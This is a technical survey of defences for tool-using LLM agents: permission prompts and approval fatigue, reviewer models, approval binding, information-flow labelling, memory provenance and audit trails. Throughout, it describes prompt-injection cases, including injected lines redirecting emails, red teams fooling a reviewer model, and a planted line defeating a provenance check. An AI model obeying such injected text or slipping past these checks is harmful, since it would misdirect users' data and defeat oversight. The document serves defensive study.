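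The translation α is harder to get right. Suppose the approved address is a mailing list that includes Alice and Bob. If α treats the address as Alice's alone, the check will pass and Bob will receive the summary. Zhou and Zhang write that a program can verify the condition if α never leaves out a possible effect, nothing can bypass the controls, and both the policy and the tools' effects are written in a suitably restricted language such as Datalog. They propose *effect contracts*, which list what each tool can read, send and change. Someone has to keep these up to date, since a tool might start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same.

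### How people answer permission prompts

The condition takes P as given, but whether P is what the user wants often depends on how carefully the user reads an approval prompt. Products differ in when they request approval and what responses they allow. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex and the sandboxed version of Claude Code interrupt the user only when an operation would leave the *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the agent works. LangChain can let the user edit a call's arguments before approving it.

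The best figures on how people respond to approval prompts come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions, although some may have rejected a plan because it was poor rather than dangerous.

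In a controlled study, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates compare different people. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. Still, individual prompts would look like a reliable safeguard only if ordinary users differed very greatly from the testers.

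People also turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which lets the agent run almost anything.

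### Letting a model review the action

Both companies now offer a model as the reviewer. In Codex, a second agent judges each request to leave the sandbox by the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes only who reviews the request, not the sandbox's limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

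Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the tool outputs, which may contain injected text. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study.

The reviewer had more trouble judging consent. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorized the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its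 drawbacks.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and 99.3% of prompt injections across three attack categories. But Trębacz and colleagues report that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled it into approving some commands. The reviewer also isn't shown what the agent does inside the sandbox.

A reviewing model estimates whether the user's existing instructions cover the action. Its verdict is not an approval in the sense defined earlier, because no person has agreed to anything new. Such a review seems preferable to a tired user clicking "yes", but it can't replace someone with the authority to widen the grant. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

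### Binding an approval to one action

When a person approves an action, the system must run that same action. Das points out that permission to "use tools" during a session does not cover particular arguments, so approval of a search can authorize a transfer. Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026), cited in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), uses the term *consent integrity* for LLM agents.

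SUDP, the protocol that Yu and colleagues designed, ties each approval to one operation and keeps the service's credential with a *custodian*, a program outside the agent. To send the summary, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes an operation o. This specifies the action, its target and its limits, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it applies.
2. The custodian creates a random value r, which it will accept only once and for a few minutes.
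3. The user's own device displays o. If the user approves, an authenticator such as a security key signs β = H(d ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins values together and d is a fixed label that prevents the signature's use for another purpose.
4. The device sends the custodian o, r, the signature and a key that helps unlock the stored credential. The channel is encrypted, so the agent cannot read the key.
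5. The custodian marks r as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the operation it received and verifies the signature.
6. It unlocks the credential, carries out o and returns only the result to the agent.

If the agent changes Alice to Bob after the user signs, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. The limit on uses also prevents the agent from using a one-time approval more than once. The device and the custodian must convert o into the same bytes, since an ambiguous format could let two different operations produce the same hash.

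Yu and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protecting secrets from someone who can read the running custodian's memory, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time the user takes to decide.

The user's signature is evidence of informed approval only for the details that the display shows. If the agent wrote the description, it could call an email to Bob "sending the report to our partner", and the user would sign without knowing the recipient. SUDP therefore requires the user's device to generate a complete display from o by a fixed rule. This prevents the agent from misleading the user with its own summary, but a complete display can be long and technical. For a large attachment, o may contain only a hash, and the user would have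 to open the file separately to see its contents.

Some consequences may not appear in o. Alice's account might forward every message to a colleague, which the user cannot tell from the address they sign. Circumstances can also change after the user signs. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which ties an approval to the relevant state of the system as well as to the action. If a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid. This only helps if someone specifies which facts matter. The experiments on independent approval used task specifications written by hand, which would be difficult to supply for every task a general assistant might receive.

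Binding also does not make users read prompts more carefully. The prompts in Anthropic's study showed the dangerous command, and 86% of the testers approved it. Under SUDP, those testers could have signed the command, and the custodian would have carried it out exactly as shown. SUDP can reduce the number of prompts by accepting one signature for a list of operations, or a standing grant for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox, but each decision then covers more actions.

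## Tracking where the values in a tool call came from

A person who approves an email can see the address on it but may not know where the agent found it. The company directory is a good source, but a document that outsiders can edit is a poor one because someone may have changed the address to divert the report. *Information-flow control* (IFC), an idea from the 1970s, lets ordinary code distinguish these cases. The code attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each call.

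### Labels and how they combine

A label usually has one part for trust (*integrity*) and one for secrecy (*confidentiality*). In a simple version, T(x) is 1 if the source of x is trusted and 0 if it is not, and R(x) is the set of addresses that may receive x. When the agent makes a new value z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

T(z) = min(T(x), T(y))

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

A summary is therefore only as trustworthy as its least trusted source, and it may be shown only to people who are allowed to see every source. Some systems use more levels of trust. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) ranks, from lowest to highest, tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, the user's messages and the operator's instructions. Merged data still take the lowest level among their sources.

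For the report task, a rule could allow `send_email(to, body)` only if

T(to) = 1 and to ∈ R(body).

Suppose that Alice and Bob may both see the approved records, and that an untrusted project note contains a contact address for the report.

| Where `to` came from | Whose address it is | T(to) = 1? | to ∈ R(body)? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company directory | Alice's | Yes | Yes | Allow |
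| Project note | Alice's | No | Yes | Deny or ask |
| Project note | Bob's | No | Yes | Deny or ask |
| Project note | An attacker's | No | No | Deny |

The secrecy condition alone would let the note redirect the report to Bob, who may read it but whom the user never named. The trust condition prevents this, but it also blocks the email when the note gives Alice's real address. The assistant can still send the email after looking Alice up in the directory or having the user confirm the address. Either step yields the same address with a label that satisfies the trust condition.

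### CaMeL and FIDES

These rules are hard to apply to an ordinary agent. Once the project note is in the prompt, it might influence anything the model writes, including an address the model copied from the directory, so strict labelling would mark every later argument as untrusted. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

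CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on the *dual LLM pattern*, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes to Simon Willison. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools, and it can return its answer in a variable that the privileged model passes on without seeing the contents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it runs a task:

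1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags for its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

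The plan for our report might be:

```
summary = summarise(approved_records)
address = extract("Alice's address", project_note)
send_email(address, summary)
```

An instruction hidden in the project note can make `extract` return the wrong address, but it can't add a fourth line that emails Bob. The address is also still recorded as coming from the note, so a policy can block its use as a recipient. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar email example, in which the injected text cannot change the subject or body and the extracted address stays marked as untrusted.

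The tags are necessary because a fixed plan does not protect the data that pass through it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example without tags in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. With tags, the reply would count as private because one of its inputs was. But tags that follow only data are not enough for every plan. If a program sends an email only when a private note mentions a merger, the recipient learns something from receiving the email, even though it contains no text from the note.

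According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure in the 2025 AgentDojo tests than three simpler defences (limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request), with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Later tests by the developers of competing systems have been less favourable. In *ToolFence*, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL with the model Qwen3-max, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and each task took about 13 times as long. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that the most effective type of attack succeeded 36% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna. They also found that CaMeL completed 0–4% of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, which are difficult for a planner that has to write its program before it has read anything. The wide gap in attack success between the two papers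 suggests that CaMeL's security depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop, so the planner can choose its next step after seeing a result. The harness labels messages, tool arguments and outputs. When a tool output is less trusted than the prompt, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have FIDES reveal them, which lowers the prompt's trust level to that of the contents. For example, an assistant can read an untrusted note when necessary, but a policy can then forbid it from sending email.

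AgentDojo has no labels, so the 2025 evaluation of FIDES used labels inferred from, for example, the task descriptions. A company that used FIDES would have to supply labels for its own data. In Li and colleagues' later test on web tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, FIDES reduced task success from 86.9% to 59.5%, while attack success rose from 4.8% to 23.8%. Defences do not usually make attacks more successful, so this result may be due more to how FIDES was adapted to those tasks than to its design.

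### Checking individual arguments

Three systems from 2026 let the main model read untrusted text and then check the arguments that it writes. ToolFence starts with a separate model that sees only the user's request and tool definitions that the developer has reviewed. This model lists the calls that the task needs and gives each argument one of three *bindings*:

- An *attested* argument must equal a value from the user's request or from a trusted record that the harness fixed before the task.
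- A *derived* argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session.
- The agent can choose a *free* argument.

For our email, `to` could be derived from the directory lookup and `body` could be free. Ordinary code then checks the tool, the stage of the work, the arguments and the number of uses left. If the agent needs a call that is not on the list, another model can grant it for this task. Bindings control where values come from but do not track who may read them, so with a free `body`, the agent could send Alice something confidential.

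On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, and tasks took 1.63 times as long. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3, removing the bindings raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the extra grants barely changed security but lowered task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

ToolFence was much weaker against long attacks that spread their instructions over several records. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence. In a separate test of the checks, ToolFence accepted five unauthorized calls, all from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". Because the account number came from the user, its provenance was no reason to refuse the calls.

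PACE builds a graph of the agent's run. Before each call, the harness freezes the arguments and compares them with values it has already recorded. An argument that matches joins the existing history of that value, and any other argument starts a new one. PACE then makes two checks:

1. The *path check* looks for a route from protected data or untrusted content to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it looks for the cheapest set of links to cut, which usually means blocking the call.
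2. The *effect check* compares what the call would do with the authority in the user's request, including the permitted resources, arguments, budget and expiry.

Li and colleagues tested each check separately on a sample of AgentDojo cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. Each check alone stopped every attack, but the path check reduced task success from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the effect check reduced it to 64.6%. When an agent reads outside documents, untrusted content has some influence on most of its useful actions, so refusing every such action is far too strict.

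The version of PACE in the main tests therefore lets the effect check restore a call that the path check has blocked. Li and colleagues prove that a stricter version cuts every recorded unsafe path, but they did not test that version. Their search for attack texts tailored to the defence succeeded in none of 30 cases, compared with 21 of 30 against an undefended agent. Across full benchmarks, PACE lowered task success by at most three percentage points. In the smaller sample, however, success on AgentDyn tasks fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

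The harness in *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) prompts the model to report, for each argument, which earlier messages or tool outputs it used and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. A classifier trained on earlier runs then estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. Calls in between go to the next layer, which allows them if their sensitive values have appeared in harmless runs and come from trusted sources. A second LLM decides the remaining cases.

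One test task shows why a value's source matters as well as the value itself. The user wants to delete a calendar event, but the agent receives an injected instruction to email Lily White, whom the user emails in other tasks. A list of approved recipients would have to allow both the injected email and the legitimate ones, or block them all. Agent-Sentry detects that her address came from a tool output, and the second LLM blocks the email because the user didn't ask for one.

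On Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. It used the second LLM for only 3.1% of decisions, which added an average of 0.07 seconds per run. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the trained classifier had few examples to learn from, and the system allowed only 69.1% of harmless runs. A version with simple rules in place of the classifier did better, as the table shows. Sequeira and Iqbal's headline figures for these two benchmarks are 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed, but they fitted and tested the rules on the same runs. The table uses results from runs that were not used for fitting.

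| System | Test | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B, most effective attack type | 48.0% → 0% | 62.6% → 59.7% |
| PACE | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna, most effective attack type | 100% → 8.1% | 73.8% → 72.1% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max, average of six attack types | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| Agent-Sentry with rules | Recorded AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | 6.8% not blocked | 87.1% of harmless runs allowed |

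Agent-Sentry's last figure is not directly comparable with the others because its tests replay recorded runs. They show whether Agent-Sentry would have interrupted the agent, but not whether the agent could then have recovered and finished the task.

### How reliable the record is

A provenance record can come from the harness, from matching values, or from the model's own report. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction and rate self-reports as the weakest evidence.

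The harness runs the tool calls, so it can record which call returned which document. CaMeL's interpreter also moves values between steps, so it can record their sources directly. Inside a model call, though, the harness has access only to the input and output. The harness must identify a source by the call it ran, never by text in the result. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a naive provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each output to the call that produced it solved the problem.

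Matching works well for account numbers and addresses, which an agent normally has to copy exactly. PACE also recognizes some mechanical re-encodings of protected data, but it misses paraphrases, translations and text split into fragments. A match also doesn't prove which copy the model used. This often doesn't matter, because if the directory contains Alice's address, the email is equally safe when the model copied the address from the project note. But if the directory lookup returned both Alice and Bob, an injected instruction could make the model choose Bob, and a check that only looks for the address in the lookup's output would still pass.

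Self-reports cover cases that matching can't, such as a figure the model calculated from several documents. But the model may be mistaken, or the same injection that changed the argument may also change the report. Agent-Sentry therefore checks whether a value reported as copied appears in the source the model named, and whether it also appears in earlier untrusted text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce the need to trust the model's reports but don't remove it.

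A denied call can also give an agent information that affects what it does next, so Chinaei records denied calls in the provenance graph along with the calls that ran.

### When one input taints everything

The usual objection to IFC is *label creep*. Merged data take the strictest label, so restrictions accumulate until the agent can do very little. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in groups of agents that remember everything they see and can never remove a label. It measures the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

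Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread, as did dividing the work among more agents, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation used no LLM and treated every call with a sensitive label as a loss, so it measures how far labels spread rather than how many real tasks would fail.

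One reply to this objection is to keep untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL and FIDES do. Another is to allow controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established mechanisms for this. *Declassification* permits a particular release of sensitive information, and *endorsement* lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. If the user confirms that the address in the project note is Alice's, the system can endorse it for this email without trusting the rest of the note.

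Asking the user about every exception would cause the approval fatigue seen with coding agents, so some systems automate the decision. FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), tracks labels strictly and runs a further check when sensitive records might reach an unknown recipient. The checker compares the outgoing text with all the records that may have influenced it, which can reveal a paraphrase or a coded reference. This makes strict labels more practical, but the reliability of the exceptions depends on the checker.

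### When the model rewrites what it reads

Conventional tracking follows values through a program's variables, but an LLM can restate a document's contents in new words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden instruction makes an agent include a confidential patient note in a memo, rewritten in polished language so that no exact string from the note remains. In another case, a poisoned search result makes the agent call a different tool, so the influence is in the choice of tool rather than in any argument.

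Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log after a run. It first compares the meaning of each sensitive call's arguments with earlier untrusted content. If it finds no similarity, it removes or changes that content and estimates whether the agent would still have made the call. In our task, if the assistant would not copy Bob without the line "please also copy Bob", that line probably caused the copy. NeuroTaint also records the source of a stored note, so it can trace the note into a later session.

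Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own 400 scenarios. It found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it flagged were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The scenarios focus on the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was built to find, so the gap may be smaller on other scenarios. NeuroTaint also runs only after the agent has acted, so it can't stop an email from being sent.

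A system can avoid estimating influence by assuming that everything in the prompt affected everything the model wrote. This misses no influence from the prompt, but it brings back label creep. *GIF* (2026) tries a middle way by estimating how much information flows between labelled tokens during the model's computation, then having an LLM judge whether the action is acceptable. More precise tracking allows more useful work, but any influence that the estimate misses goes unchecked.

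### When memory drops the source

An agent with long-term memory condenses its conversations into short notes and uses them in later tasks. If a web page claims that the user lives in Seattle, the note may become "The user lives in Seattle", as if the user had said so. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*. Even if the claim is true, the agent can no longer tell whether it is allowed to use it to change the user's profile.

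Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation, the user stated a fact or instruction directly, and in the other, the same content came from a source that could not authorize its later use, such as a tool output or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested each of seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided it only by storing none of the unauthorized claims. On average, 17.8% of these claims entered memory with too much authority, 8.2% were stored with the right status, and the rest were left out.

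Zhan and colleagues gave agents memories with the source removed. The agents took the requested action in 50.3% of the unauthorized cases and 49.4% of the authorized ones, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory reduced the rate in unauthorized cases only to 40.5%. Adding a correct authority label as a separate field reduced it to 5.8%.

The proposed remedy stores such a label with every memory. A model identifies the message that supports the memory, and code sets the label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. In a test of the whole process, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none. The number of authorized tasks completed barely changed, from 139 to 140. The completion rate was low partly because some facts never entered memory, and a label can't restore them.

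Giving each memory the lowest authority found anywhere in the conversation cut unauthorized actions to 5.1%, but it did the same to authorized ones, because almost every conversation contained something untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia recommend summarizing trusted and untrusted messages separately, or recording the source of each claim. For our assistant, "the user wants the report sent to Alice" and "the project note gives this address for Alice" would then be two memories with different labels.

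The policy in Zhan and colleagues' test was deliberately simple and gave all tool outputs the lowest authority. It would treat an address from the company directory the same as one from a stranger's web page, so a working system would need separate labels for tools whose output it trusts.

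## What an agent's audit trail has to record

Grants, approvals and source labels help an investigator only if the harness records them. Developers often keep agent logs to find bugs and measure costs, and those logs leave out much of what an audit needs.

### An ordinary trace of a tool call

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. A *trace* covers one run and consists of *spans*, each describing one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for agents. With the default settings, the span for our email might look like this:

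```
name:        execute_tool send_email
start, end:  10:42:07.113, 10:42:07.512
operation:   execute_tool
tool name:   send_email
tool type:   function
call id:     call_31
```

An investigator can learn from this span that the agent sent an email and how long the call took, but not who received the email or what it said. The conventions make recording a call's arguments and result optional because these may contain sensitive information. By default, the trace also omits the user's instructions and the model's inputs and outputs. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately and putting a reference to it in the span, but the conventions do not yet define a common way to write the reference.

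If the developer turns on the optional fields, the span will include Alice's address and the text of the summary. It still has no standard field for the source of the address, the grant that covered the email or the user's approval of this version. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them. The standard fields may also change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

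### What influenced an action and what supports it

Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support, and even a log of all the content would show only influence. If sales rose by 8% according to the summary but by 6% according to the record behind it, someone has to compare the two figures to find the contradiction.

Wang and colleagues therefore describe two views of a run. The first is a graph of everything that happened, including which step led to which. The second keeps only the links that bear on evidence, such as support, contradiction and the derivation of one text from another. If content flowed from a document into a claim but nobody has judged whether the document supports the claim, the second view contains only a *candidate* link. Different runs can produce the same second view, so an auditor who wants to know how the agent behaved also needs the first.

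Their survey applies this framework to 71 works and finds three gaps:

- Few systems use detailed provenance for more than one purpose, such as both debugging and safety.
- No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.
- Few works report traces that reveal tampering or carry proof of how they were produced.

The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions, so it could have missed systems that fill these gaps, particularly recent industrial ones. Nobody outside the team coded the results.

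### Audit rules applied to recorded runs

A more direct way to find out what logs lack is to apply audit rules to them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote rules in a logic that can express the order and timing of events. One of them is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

which means that at all times (□), every destructive action *a* must have an approval at some earlier point (◆). Four similar rules cover payments, sending data outside, removing protections, and changing devices or settings. Kekatos and colleagues applied all five to recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each combine several ordinary-looking calls.

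The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), far too many for a system that would block every flagged call. The main reason was missing information in the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only 6 of the STAC runs did. Without approvals, the rule above flags every destructive action, as a list of keywords would. Neither collection had timestamps, so a rule such as "the user consented within the last 24 hours" could not be tested.

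In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so better logging software would not have recovered the approvals. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used to test FORGE. τ-bench's instructions require the agent to ask before it changes a booking or an order, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before such a change. A harness's approval field will stay empty if the agent never asks for approval.

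Other context made the rules more precise. In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. When the rule allowed payments to payees that had appeared earlier in the account data, it caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the same change also reduced false alarms in a larger sample from many models.

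The planted line described earlier, which defeated a naive provenance check, comes from this study. It got 94% of the flagged banking runs past the naive check, but none past a corrected rule that tied each payee to a lookup the agent had made. On logs without planted lines, the two rules gave identical results, so a developer who tests only on such logs cannot tell which one is safe.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that each event include twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, trust domain, state before and state after. The harness has all of these when it makes a call, so recording them should add little overhead.

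### Finding the step that caused a failure

Audits also have to establish where a run went wrong, even when nobody attacked it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The goal is to find the *decisive error*. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the run that would result from correcting the mistake at step *t* and adjusting the later steps. The mistake is decisive if

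Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one is the decisive error. Suppose our assistant misreads a figure at step 5 and puts the wrong number in the summary at step 9, and the reviewing agent misses the mistake at step 11. Correcting step 5 would have prevented the failure, so the misreading is the decisive error.

People also have trouble finding these errors. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels. The errors can also reasonably be defined in more than one way. The definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would place the error in our example at step 11, because the reviewing agent's job was to catch such mistakes and the task could still be saved until then.

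In the original tests, the best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Shah and Kathrotia note that models also performed poorly on TRAIL, another set of agent traces in which people had marked the errors.

Later methods improve on this by following the dependencies between steps. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model links each step to the earlier ones it used, for example a calculation to the lookup that supplied a number. The model then picks out suspicious steps and traces where each possible error came from and what it affected. It chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have turned the failure into a success. With three recent models, DeFA found the exact step in 48.9–52.7% of the Who&When logs.

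Much of the gain since 2025 probably comes from better models. Deng and colleagues reran the three original methods with the same recent models, and the best method reached 31.5–37.5% accuracy. The links showing how errors spread also helped. When Deng and colleagues removed them but kept the same candidate steps, DeFA's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Even with the links, its accuracy was only 17.2% on the longest logs, which had 33 to 130 steps. *FALAT* (2026), another dependency-based method, was also less accurate on harder cases, with 46.0% for algorithm-generated agent systems and 29.1% for hand-crafted ones.

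Some newer results look much better, but they depend heavily on how the failures arose:

| Method | Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original method, 2025 | Who&When | Natural | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | Natural | 48.9–52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, text | Injected | 76.3–80.3% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, text | Injected | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant | Natural | 27.1% |

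According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers of Who&When Pro created its failures by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that failed as a result. The faulty step is therefore known, but an inserted error may stand out more than a natural one. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns from labelled failures which words and text fragments distinguish the faulty step. It had 6,257 failures for training and testing in Who&When Pro but only 218 in TraceElephant, which may also explain part of the drop.

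Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark to test how much finding the step that caused a failure depends on what the log records. The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it received. With complete traces, the standard method in their tests found the exact step in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the system from suspicious points raised the average only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The inputs therefore mattered more than the ability to rerun the agent, but OpenTelemetry's default settings leave them out.

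### Eight places where state moves

Shah and Kathrotia argue that ordinary traces miss many failures because they focus on model and tool calls. An agent's information is in the prompt, the session history, long-term memory, and the environment of files and services. Many failures occur when the harness moves information between these places or hands it to another agent. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight such transfers and specify what to record at each. The examples below apply this list to the report task.

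| Transfer | What could go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A record containing "please also copy Bob" enters the prompt | Source, labels, content hash and the tool call that returned it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads a rule that no control enforces | Hashes of rule files, tool definitions and memories; which rules have controls |
| Compaction | A shortened history omits "send only to Alice" | User constraints and identifiers kept or lost; a pointer to the full history |
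| Memory write | The assistant stores an unverified address | Source, authority label and result of any verification |
| Consolidation | Merging two memories loses the source of one | The original memories, their labels and any revoked entries |
| Action | The email contains a version the user never approved | Tool, arguments, their sources, approval and number of uses |
| Rollback | The harness restores the files but not the model's state | Identifiers of all saved states; effects already carried out |
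| Delegation | The reviewing agent receives too much access | Task, data and permissions passed on; the result returned |

Compaction and rollback are easy to overlook because neither involves a tool call. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that shorten an agent's history kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Rollback can leave data from an abandoned attempt in the KV cache, where the model's server stores intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt. In another study, such data changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request no longer contained the abandoned text.

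Ordinary code in the harness writes each record to a store that the agent cannot change. Outsiders can still try to flood the log with events or steer the agent towards an action that the harness doesn't record.

### A complete record of the email to Alice

All eight transfers use one format with six parts. Assume that the user has approved version 2 of the summary and has also asked the assistant to save a copy in the project folder. The record for the email could then be:

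```
1 EVENT
  transfer         action
  session, step    report-0412, step 14
  time             2026-12-03T10:42:07Z
  previous record  sha256:9c1e...

2 AUTHORITY
  actor            assistant's model, call_31
  principal        user-117
  grant            grant-5: send the summary to Alice
  approval         appr-8: summary version 2, to Alice
  times used       1 of 1

3 INPUTS
  to               seg-22, sha256:41ab...
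                   from directory lookup call_27; trusted
  body             seg-30, sha256:e07d...
                   version 2, from records seg-11 and seg-12
                   trusted; may go to Alice or Bob

4 OUTPUTS
  reply            seg-31, sha256:b35f...
                   "accepted", from the mail server; trusted
  full content     archive/report-0412/14

5 CHECKS
  tool             send_email(to=seg-22, body=seg-30)
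  recipient        matches appr-8: pass (fixed code)
  body             hash matches appr-8: pass (fixed code)
  disclosure       Alice may see all sources: pass (fixed code)
  constraint       send only to Alice
  still to do      save a copy in the project folder

6 STATE
  saved states     mail env-9, history h-14, memory m-3
  model cache      not visible (hosted model)
```

Each record contains the hash of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. The archive holds the full text under separate access rules, so most people who work with the log don't need to see the summary itself.

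An auditor can use this record to confirm that the assistant sent exactly the text the user approved. If the assistant had sent version 3, the hash of the body would not match the approval. The identifier `seg-22` points to the record of the directory lookup. The use count shows whether the assistant used one approval for several emails.

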